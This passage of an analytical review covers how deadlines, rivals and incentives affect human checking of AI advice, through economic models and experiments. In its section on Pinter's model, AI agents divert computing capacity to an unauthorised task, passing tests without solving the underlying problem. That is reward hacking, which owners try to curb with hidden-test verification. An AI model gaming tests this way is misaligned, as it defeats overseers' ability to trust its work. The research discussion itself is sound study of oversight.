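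Fahn and colleagues also describe how AI can make careful work more expensive for the employer even if passable work fails as often as before. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose a passable report used to take $40 of effort and a careful one $60, and AI reduces these to $5 and $35. The extra effort of being careful grows from $20 to $30, so if passable work fails one time in five, the payment needed to keep the worker careful rises from $100 to $150. The employer may then redesign the job around passable work, and in some cases both the employer and the worker end up worse off.

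None of these results depends on a deadline or a rival, so the models predict that even a monopoly with no time pressure may check its AI's advice less as the AI improves.

### Planted errors, audits and pay for effort

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for the errors they find instead of for correct results. The employer plants errors in a share ρ of the advice and pays a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. A careful check earns ρb on average, so it is worthwhile if ρb is at least k, whatever the AI's own error rate. In the $5 example, the employer could plant errors in 5% of reports and pay $100 for each one the reviewer catches. The average payment would be $5 per report, compared with $500 under the earlier scheme when the AI errs 1% of the time. The earlier scheme costs so much more because it pays careless reviewers almost as much as careful ones, whereas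 careless reviewers earn no bonuses for planted errors.

As in a reliance drill, the planted errors have to look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but an organisation may not have enough of them. In simulations, combining the scheme with a better choice of which cases to send to people cut the cost of reaching the same statistical precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. Those savings assume that reviewers respond to the bonuses exactly as the theory predicts.

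Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure a missed one never affects a real decision. That is fairly easy with insurance claims, which can wait until the end of the day, but much harder when people act on the advice within minutes.

Audits are more useful when they examine how the reviewer worked, such as which sources they opened and which figures they recalculated. Huang and colleagues model a payment for checking effort that the employer can observe, and find that it leads more workers to check. In their numerical example, when the payment covers a fifth of the cost of checking, a worker with an effort cost of 2 starts to check at a skill level one-fifth lower. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses that improved joint performance also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks completed.

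In the first example, a two-minute check can catch no more than 33% of the errors, however large the bonus. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon recommends, among other things, making inspection faster or easier. That helps with deadlines as well as motivation. If the reviewer could search twice as fast, a two-minute check would catch 55% of the errors. Without a deadline, and with a delay cost of 0.1, doubling the search speed would cut the best checking time from 11.5 minutes to 7.5 and halve the loss from missed errors.

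Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose all the errors in the first example occur in a fifth of the cases, and the person can recognise those cases. The advice in them would then be wrong 25% of the time, and the person would check each one for almost 20 minutes and skip the rest. Across all cases, the average checking time would fall to about four minutes, and the average loss from missed errors would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. But the difficult cases would need more time than before, so this works only if those decisions can wait.

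## What rivals add: race models and field tests of competition

Whether a decision can wait often depends on what someone else is doing. Suppose two news agencies obtain the same leaked accounts, and both read in an AI summary that the company is insolvent. An agency gains 10 by publishing the story first and loses 100 by publishing it if it is false, whether or not it was first. The summary is wrong 5% of the time. An editor who checks for s minutes finds a share 1 − exp(−0.2s) of the errors, as in the earlier example of a single decision-maker.

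If the other agency has a 5% chance of publishing in any given minute, each minute of checking costs the editor about 5% of 10, or 0.5. In general, the delay cost that a rival creates is roughly

c = (chance of pre-emption per minute) × (prize for being first)

At c = 0.5, the best check lasts 3.5 minutes and catches half of the errors. If the other agency stops checking, the chance of pre-emption doubles to 10% a minute and c rises to 1. Even the first minute of checking then removes no more expected loss than the delay adds, so the best check is zero minutes. The formula slightly overstates the expected loss from waiting, because an agency can lose the scoop only once. An exact calculation gives 4.6 minutes instead of 3.5, but still gives zero once the chance doubles.

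This can leave both agencies worse off. If each editor expects the other to check for a few minutes, both do, but if each expects the other to publish at once, both publish unchecked, because neither gains by being the only one to check. Each agency gets the scoop about half the time either way, but its expected loss from errors is 5 if neither checks and about 2.5 if both do. Both editors would prefer that both check, but an editor who can't see what the other newsroom is doing may be afraid to.

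Both agencies would do even better with a longer check. If both waited ten minutes, the expected loss from errors would fall to 0.7 each, and readers would get the news ten minutes later. But either agency could then take the whole prize by publishing a minute early, so an agreement to wait needs enforcement. News embargoes provide it. A source gives several outlets the same document and a common publication time, and can cut off an outlet that publishes early. The agencies lose little as a group under an embargo, because whatever one loses by being second, the other gains.

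### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, with a payoff of 0 for every team.

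A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity is μ, which is large when skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

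safety level = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. For other assumptions about what teams know, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
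| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more enmity, and safer when skill counts for more. Surprisingly, it is safest when teams don't know anyone's skill level, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If every team knows every skill level, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes full precautions when it is far ahead and almost none when a rival is just behind.

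Extra teams can lower the risk in one situation, when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Every team gives up precautions in these cases, but the most skilled team still wins, just as it would if all the teams were completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually, with each team lowering its safety a little in response to the others. They suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Keeping skill levels secret would also help in many cases, but they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

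The percentages depend on the model's units and are not estimates of any real risk. The disaster in the model also harms every team equally, whereas most bad AI advice harms the firm that follows it or that firm's customers. The teams compete only once, face no laws, and cannot catch each other cutting precautions. The model is useful for the direction of its effects, especially the prediction that a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, which researchers could look for in real competition.

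### Liability, and whether markets buy too little checking

Firms can also compete on cost, without racing to be first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a firm with a limited budget for verification. The cost of verifying a task rises with the checker's wage and the time before mistakes come to light, and falls with the checker's experience. The firm automates some tasks that are cheap to automate even though verifying them would exceed its budget, because it weighs the cost of a check against only its own share of the damage.

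Suppose work is wrong 2% of the time and each mistake does $50,000 of damage, of which the firm bears a tenth. A check that catches every error costs $300. It would prevent $1,000 of expected damage per job, but it would save the firm only $100, so the firm does not check. A competitor that does check has expected costs $200 higher per job and may lose its customers. If the law made firms pay for all the damage, the firm that skipped the check would instead have expected costs $700 higher per job, and competition would favour the firm that checked.

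*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes liability, warranties and insurance for this reason, and proves within its model that a larger verification budget never reduces the share of automated work that people can afford to verify. Suppose each agency in the news example had to pay another 100 in damages for a false report. An editor whose rival publishes at once would then check for 3.5 minutes instead of not at all. The rival would start checking too. If that brought the chance of pre-emption back to 5% a minute, the best check would last 6.9 minutes and catch three quarters of the errors.

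Liability does not give anyone more time to decide, and it works less well when the damage appears years later or when nobody can trace it to a particular decision. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a large accident, although compulsory insurance could help if the insurer demanded evidence of checks.

Firms can also buy too much verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding for the agent. Useful AI work also needs human workers, whose number is fixed.

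An owner who verifies more gets more useful work from the agent and expects a higher profit. When all owners verify more, they compete for the same workers, which raises wages. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable than each owner expected, and the agents shift some capacity back to the unauthorised task. If this were the only effect, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

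But diverted capacity also makes an economy-wide loss more likely, which no single owner takes into account. In Pinter's model, the benefit of reducing that risk may or may not outweigh the effect on wages, so owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. However, the model shows that welfare rises when firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, even where adding verification without changing capacity would not raise it.

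The two papers differ mostly on how much of the damage falls on others. There is little reason to presume that a firm checks too little if its mistakes harm only itself, but the case for liability is much stronger if one firm's mistake can spread through software that thousands of firms share. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply a 0.1% to 1.3% yearly probability of an economy-wide loss, but these answers are guesses.

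Neither paper models pre-emption, so both are more informative about a firm that undercuts its competitors by checking less than about one that beats them to a decision. Pinter's verification is also a control on an agent that does the work itself, which differs from a person's check of advice before acting on it.

### Scientists who race to publish

Scientists face both a prize for being first and a choice about how careful to be. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two researchers who work on the same problem without knowing how far the other has got. Let m be the time a researcher spends on the project, Q(m) the quality of the result and π the probability of finishing first. The winner gets a share a of the project's value and the other researcher gets a smaller share b. If later rewards lose value at a rate r, each researcher chooses m to maximise

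exp(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πa + (1 − π)b]

where P is the project's potential, meaning how important the result would be. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to stop is when

Q′/Q = r + |π′|(a − b)/[πa + (1 − π)b]

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more work. The last term is the proportion of expected credit that the extra work puts at risk. It plays the same role as the loss from delay in the news example. It is zero if both researchers get equal credit, and it grows if a rival is likely to be in the race or if the two probably started at about the same time. Because important problems attract more researchers, the model predicts that scientists rush the most important work the most.

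Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive suits this test because it has objective scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. They used facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They treated this prediction as the project's potential and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

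High-potential projects were about 60% more likely to involve two teams working on the same protein at the same time. Low-potential projects typically took 1.8 years. Researchers finished high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The same researchers produced lower-quality structures on their high-potential projects than on their other projects.

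The quality gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the structure, to check whether important proteins are simply harder to work on. They also looked at publicly funded groups tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible, which published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups had less reason to race but should have met the same technical difficulties. Their quality also fell as potential rose, though less steeply. Subtracting their decline from that of other researchers leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which is the best estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low, since the publicly funded groups may have cared somewhat about being first.

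Teams that turned out to have a rival finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse, which fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that researchers respond to the rivals they fear, many of whom never appear in the archive. So they also compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the statistical model links that difference to about two months less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations. This supports their explanation, provided that human proteins do not differ in quality for some other reason.

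Hill and Stein measured planned checks in a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on it, and the others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Yet their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4% lower. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating or adding experiments. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences found broadly similar effects.

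This supports the objection less than the fall in quality suggests. The scientists planned to save a third of their time while keeping nearly all the checks on the list. They may have meant to do each check less thoroughly, which the survey did not ask about, and few people like to admit that they would skip one. But much of the lost quality may have come from shorter experimental work, such as less time spent growing good crystals, rather than from missing checks.

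Later researchers closed about three quarters of the quality gap, measured by the best later version of each protein. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and improvements usually required a completely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Many decisions based on AI advice cannot be redone later in this way.

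Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to rush. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that team to work out the structure. Teams could still race to grow the crystals, but the winner then had time to be careful. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of being first by promising not to penalise a paper because a similar one appeared shortly before it.

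### Car inspections and hospitals

Competition could weaken a check even when nobody is racing. Suppose the law requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and lets them choose among private garages. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution that a lenient test allows affects everyone who breathes the air. A garage that fails a car may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor, which gives it a reason to be lenient too. The temptation grows if the law also fixes the price of a test, because garages cannot compete by charging less.

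In this example the product is itself a check, and competition could reduce it to a formality even when there is enough time to do it properly. An AI auditor could be similarly tempted to go easy on clients who can switch to a more lenient auditor.

Competition between hospitals could improve care or worsen it. The purchasers who award contracts may see how long patients wait but not how many die. A hospital can then win contracts by shortening its waiting times, even if it does so by moving staff away from care that would have saved lives.

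If purchasers could also see reliable death rates, the same competition would reward better care. Fixing the price of each treatment would help too, because a hospital could no longer win a contract by charging less.

The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on whether customers can see quality. If they can, a firm that drops its checks may lose business, but if they see only speed or price, a firm that keeps its checks is paying for something its customers never notice.

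Competition protects a check only if the people choosing can see the quality, want it, and are willing to wait for it. Drivers who know that a garage is lenient may prefer it for that reason. In the protein races, the archive could measure quality objectively and the model assumes that better work earns more credit, but researchers still had a reason to hurry because the first team got most of the credit.

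### From these cases to AI advice

This condition gives different predictions for different uses of AI. If a law firm files a brief with invented citations, the opposing lawyers can discover them within days, and the firm's reputation suffers. Competition should therefore encourage law firms to check citations. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot tell whether anyone checked the AI's assessment, and the lender may never learn that the applicant would have repaid. Competition gives the lender little reason to check, and some reason to spend less on checking than its rivals.

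Disclosure might help where customers care about quality but cannot see it. Firms could publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch, but an outside body would have to choose the errors so that firms couldn't improve their results by planting easy ones. In a case like the emissions tests, disclosure could make things worse by helping customers find the most lenient inspector, so a regulator would have to punish leniency directly.

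The protein research does not involve AI advice, and it mostly measures the quality of finished work instead of the time people spent checking it. Its projects also last months or years. A scientist who expects a rival can plan a shorter experiment and still choose which checks to keep. Someone with two minutes to act has far fewer ways to save time, so the small drop in planned checks among scientists may be weak evidence about urgent decisions.

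AI could shift the balance between speed and quality in either direction. Since 2013 the Protein Data Bank has required most structures to pass through automatic validation before scientists can deposit them, and a racing team cannot skip this step. Similar compulsory, automatic checks could also protect AI-assisted work, at least against errors that software can detect. But such checks cannot make up for the months that a team did not spend on its crystals. Likewise, if a hurried reviewer never looked at the original evidence, a final automatic test may have nothing to compare the AI's advice with.

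To test the effect of competition directly, researchers could follow firms that use the same AI tool while competitors enter or leave their markets, and count how many planted errors the firms' reviewers catch before and after each change. Researchers would also need to record caseloads and deadlines. If reviewers caught fewer errors after a competitor arrived, but only in firms that had raised caseloads, hiring more reviewers could restore the checks without any agreement between the competitors.

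## Experiments that put people with AI advice under time limits

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a deadline because researchers can change the time allowed and keep everything else the same, whereas even years of observing firms might not, since firms change many things at once.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008) for the finding that they rely on it more, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for the finding that they rely on it less. The second finding may not mean that people were good at rejecting wrong advice. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Rieger and Manzey's experiment had 4.5 or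 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag, and agreed with many of the wrong recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, because people may ignore more of the advice overall and still accept much of the advice that is wrong. Salatino and colleagues also cite Tatasciore and Loft (2024), whose participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the system's errors in 12 seconds than in 25.

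### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. For each puzzle, participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

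In the first study, 359 people worked on puzzles without a time limit. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, although a little careful reasoning would have exposed the errors. Overreliance can therefore be very common even without time pressure.

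The second study added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants, while the other 257 had as long as they liked. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, so overreliance was high in both groups but no higher with the limit.

They also followed right answers less often under the limit, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. Someone who is checking advice should reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Without the limit, people rejected 25.4% of the wrong answers and 19.7% of the right ones, which is weak evidence of checking. With the limit, they rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers (27.7%) than of the right ones (32.6%). The change was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

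Accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available fell from 51.9% to 38.9% under the time limit. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so part of this fall may come from people who gave no answer. In some real decisions, giving no answer would be safer than accepting a bad one.

Timeouts may also have hidden a rise in overreliance, if they counted as not following the advice. If timeouts caused the whole drop in following right answers, about 16% of the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot would have ended without an answer. If wrong advice led to timeouts as often as right advice did, people would have followed wrong advice in about 86% of the cases in which they answered, compared with 74.6% without a limit. Reporting timeouts separately would show whether this happened.

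When the chatbot's answer was right, the time limit reduced accuracy less among people who used the chatbot regularly. Their accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3%, while that of people who consulted it at most once fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, regular users solved 20.4% of the puzzles without the limit and 12.1% with it. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison shows why a hurried person might sensibly rely on advice that is usually right. In this experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and participants had not been told this.

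### Professionals against a countdown

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are reliable only above a certain share. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who do this work, most of them with over 15 years' experience, to make the estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone, and two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimates shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates, including the mistaken ones, came from a working system, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

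To measure how far people move towards advice, researchers often use the *weight of advice*. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight is

w = (F − I)/(A − I)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it.

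Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the initial one and the advice. But if the expert moves from 20% to 10% when the AI advised 40%, the ordinary weight is −0.5 and the variant is 0.25. The variant therefore counts a move away from the advice as some reliance on it.

The average weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In a regression predicting the final estimate from the AI's estimate and the expert's own earlier one, the coefficient on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient on the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Someone with two independent, equally accurate estimates does well to average them, which means giving each a weight of 0.5, so neither result shows by itself that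 the experts behaved badly.

The clearest harm came when wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the threshold for one genetic test, as the true value. The experts replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one, in line with wrong AI advice, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those with good advice, so it isn't comparable with the 72% in the puzzle study. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert may judge a borderline image differently two weeks later.

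In those 19 cases, the estimates missed the true value by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, but the errors varied so widely that a gap this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. Across all the estimates made with AI, the countdown raised the average error only from 11.7 to 12.2 points. Without AI, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3, so the advice may have offset some of the harm from hurrying.

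Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide, within 4 or 15 seconds, whether to attack. In some blocks of trials, an AI recommendation appeared after participants had reviewed the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of those that set a military gain against possible harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or AI advice on these rates.

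The participants did feel less responsible with AI and with less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. A person who feels less responsible may have less reason to check, but the experiment did not test that link, and Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

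### Where overreliance rose

The clearest rise comes from an older experiment by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The screen showed everything they needed to check the AI's recommendation completely. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned red at zero but did not cut them off.

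In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with clocks on the screen and some without. When the recommendation was visible from the start, people with clocks followed 59% of the wrong or inferior recommendations, compared with 41% for people without clocks. They also spent less time on each alien, averaging 41 seconds compared with 76.

Under time pressure, the accuracy scores of people with AI advice fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while those of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Following the AI more readily was therefore a fairly good way to cope with the time limit, even though more of the AI's errors got through. It would have been a bad strategy if a wrong medicine had done far more harm than a right one did good.

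In another experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against the clock kept up the faster pace after it was removed. If this also happens at work, people may not resume checking AI advice as soon as a deadline is lifted.

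People may also rush more than a deadline requires. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review, saw an AI verdict that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. For some reviews they earned 50 cents if right, and for others only if right within 30 seconds. They took about 30 seconds on average without the limit and 20 with it.

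Haduong and Smith report that the time limit made people worse at keeping a correct judgment and at accepting a correction, and they attribute this to anxiety about the clock. One participant admitted going along with the AI on the timed reviews. In the statistical analysis, however, time pressure had a reliable effect only on overall accuracy. People also had little basis for checking the AI's advice. They can tell such reviews apart only about 55% of the time, so another ten seconds of reading might not have exposed many errors.

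### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time allowed | How the advice arrived | Wrong advice followed with more time | With less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | No limit or 30 seconds | Chatbot people could choose to consult | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Swaroop and colleagues | No clock or a 60-second target | On screen from the start | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues | No clock or a 60-second target | After a first answer | 36% | 44% |
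| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds | On screen, two weeks after a first estimate | 7% of all estimates | 7% of all estimates |

A deadline can remove only the checks that people would otherwise have made. With unlimited time, the puzzle solvers who consulted the chatbot already followed three quarters of its wrong answers, so a deadline could remove little checking. The people treating aliens followed fewer than half of the bad recommendations when they had no time limit, so a deadline could increase their overreliance more.

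Getting the advice can also use up some of the time allowed for a decision. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot, type a question and read the reply within their 30 seconds. Someone in a hurry might skip the chatbot or run out of time before using its answer. Swaroop and colleagues put the recommendation in a red box next to the question, where following it took less effort than working out the answer. The faster people can read advice, the more a time limit should favour accepting it.

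It also matters whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compare two earlier experiments that seem to contradict each other. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the recommendation after people had made their own judgment, and people with more time were more likely to accept it. People in a hurry may have stayed close to whatever came first in both experiments. If so, a time limit would increase reliance on advice that comes first and reduce reliance on advice that comes second.

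Finally, comparing two time limits reveals little about whether time pressure makes people skip checks if a proper check fits into neither limit, or into both. Counting every cell in an image would be more accurate than estimating by eye, but pathologists rarely have time for it in routine work, and 20 seconds is too short for it, just as ten is. Few of these experiments measured how long a competent check takes before setting the limit. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether people skipped a check they had time to make or never had enough time.

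Rosbach and colleagues also point out that hospital pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, and seldom because each case has a time limit. Most of these experiments test a short decision window, whereas many reviewers at work face a high decision tempo. A reviewer with a long queue can still spend ten minutes on one suspicious case and make up the time on others.

### Higher stakes, rewards and feedback

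Evidence is mixed on whether raising the stakes makes people check AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), participants looked at X-rays of invented creatures and decided whether each had a disease. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening and could lose a £4.50 bonus, which they had to be more accurate to keep.

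The group with higher stakes took longer over its decisions, yet followed wrong advice more often. When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer in 42% of cases with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgment and handed the responsibility to the AI. The analysis included only 52 people, so the result needs repeating. Still, it shows that people who take longer over a decision don't necessarily check the advice carefully, which is a problem for anyone who judges reviewers by their time logs.

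When Haduong and Smith took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, people spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed.

Shaw and Nave had more success in their third study, which had 450 participants and no time limit. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. It also rejected fewer of the right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%, so its members were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

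The study cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. The feedback may have mattered more, since it let them discover that the chatbot was often wrong. Feedback this quick is rare outside a laboratory.

Even with rewards and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

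*When Thinking Pays Off* tested different rewards under time pressure. In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to label 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's label or label it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct label. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had labelled the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had labelled the photograph themselves and the AI had low confidence about it.

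| Payment | AI label accepted | Correct labels | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus for working alone | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every photograph almost stopped people from formally accepting the AI's labels, but they often gamed it by choosing to do the work themselves and then entering the AI's label. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs that people usually label better than the AI.

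The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 16.3 correct labels per person without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer who counted correct labels per shift would see a drop, even though each label was more likely to be correct. A firm whose rivals pay only for output might find this bonus hard to keep.

A newer trial could show more directly whether people look at advice before adopting it. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to give 400 people timed counting tasks and fine them 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents per mistake. Participants press one button to see the AI's answer and another to copy it, so the researchers can record the two steps separately. Because all participants work under time limits, the trial will show the effect of larger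 fines under a deadline but not the effect of the deadline itself.

### Making people answer first

If people stay close to the first answer they see, designers can let them form their own opinion before showing the AI's advice. Some systems require people to answer first, and others only delay the advice. Haduong and Smith cite evidence from Rastogi and colleagues that a delay makes people stay less close to the AI's answer.

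Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of making people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, under time pressure. People who had to answer first followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% when the recommendation was on screen from the start. But they took 55 seconds to treat each alien instead of 41, and their accuracy was about the same (0.76 against 0.74). In 20 minutes, they would treat about 22 aliens instead of 29. Where speed matters, that is a large loss, and a competitor might well not accept it.

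Less time is lost if the system requires a first answer only when it is likely to help. In an exploratory analysis of the half of participants who relied most on bad advice, Swaroop and colleagues found that requiring a first answer under time pressure raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but mainly slowed people down on easy ones. A system could identify within a few minutes which users tend to accept all advice, since people who did so in the first half of the session usually did so in the second. Judging in advance which cases are hard may be more difficult.

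Answering a question first can also make people use AI more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. People without help scored 33% on average, those who could ask ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those who could answer first and then ask it scored 67%. This last group sent ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the group that had it from the start, perhaps because trying the puzzles themselves had made them less sure of the obvious answer.

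ChatGPT's replies were always right in the *Thinking Twice* experiment, so asking more questions could only help. In Shaw and Nave's second study, people who opened the chatbot did worse than others when its answer was wrong. *Thinking Twice* therefore shows that answering first can make people more curious, but not that it protects them from bad advice. The experiment also did not vary how much time people had.

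When time is short, people may do best to form a first judgment while the evidence is still coming in. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians to decide within a time limit whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, an AI system summarised the information as it arrived and gave its recommendation only at the end. Many clinicians had already formed an opinion by then and used the recommendation to test it. Although some of the recommendations were wrong, clinicians made more correct decisions than they did without AI and took no longer.

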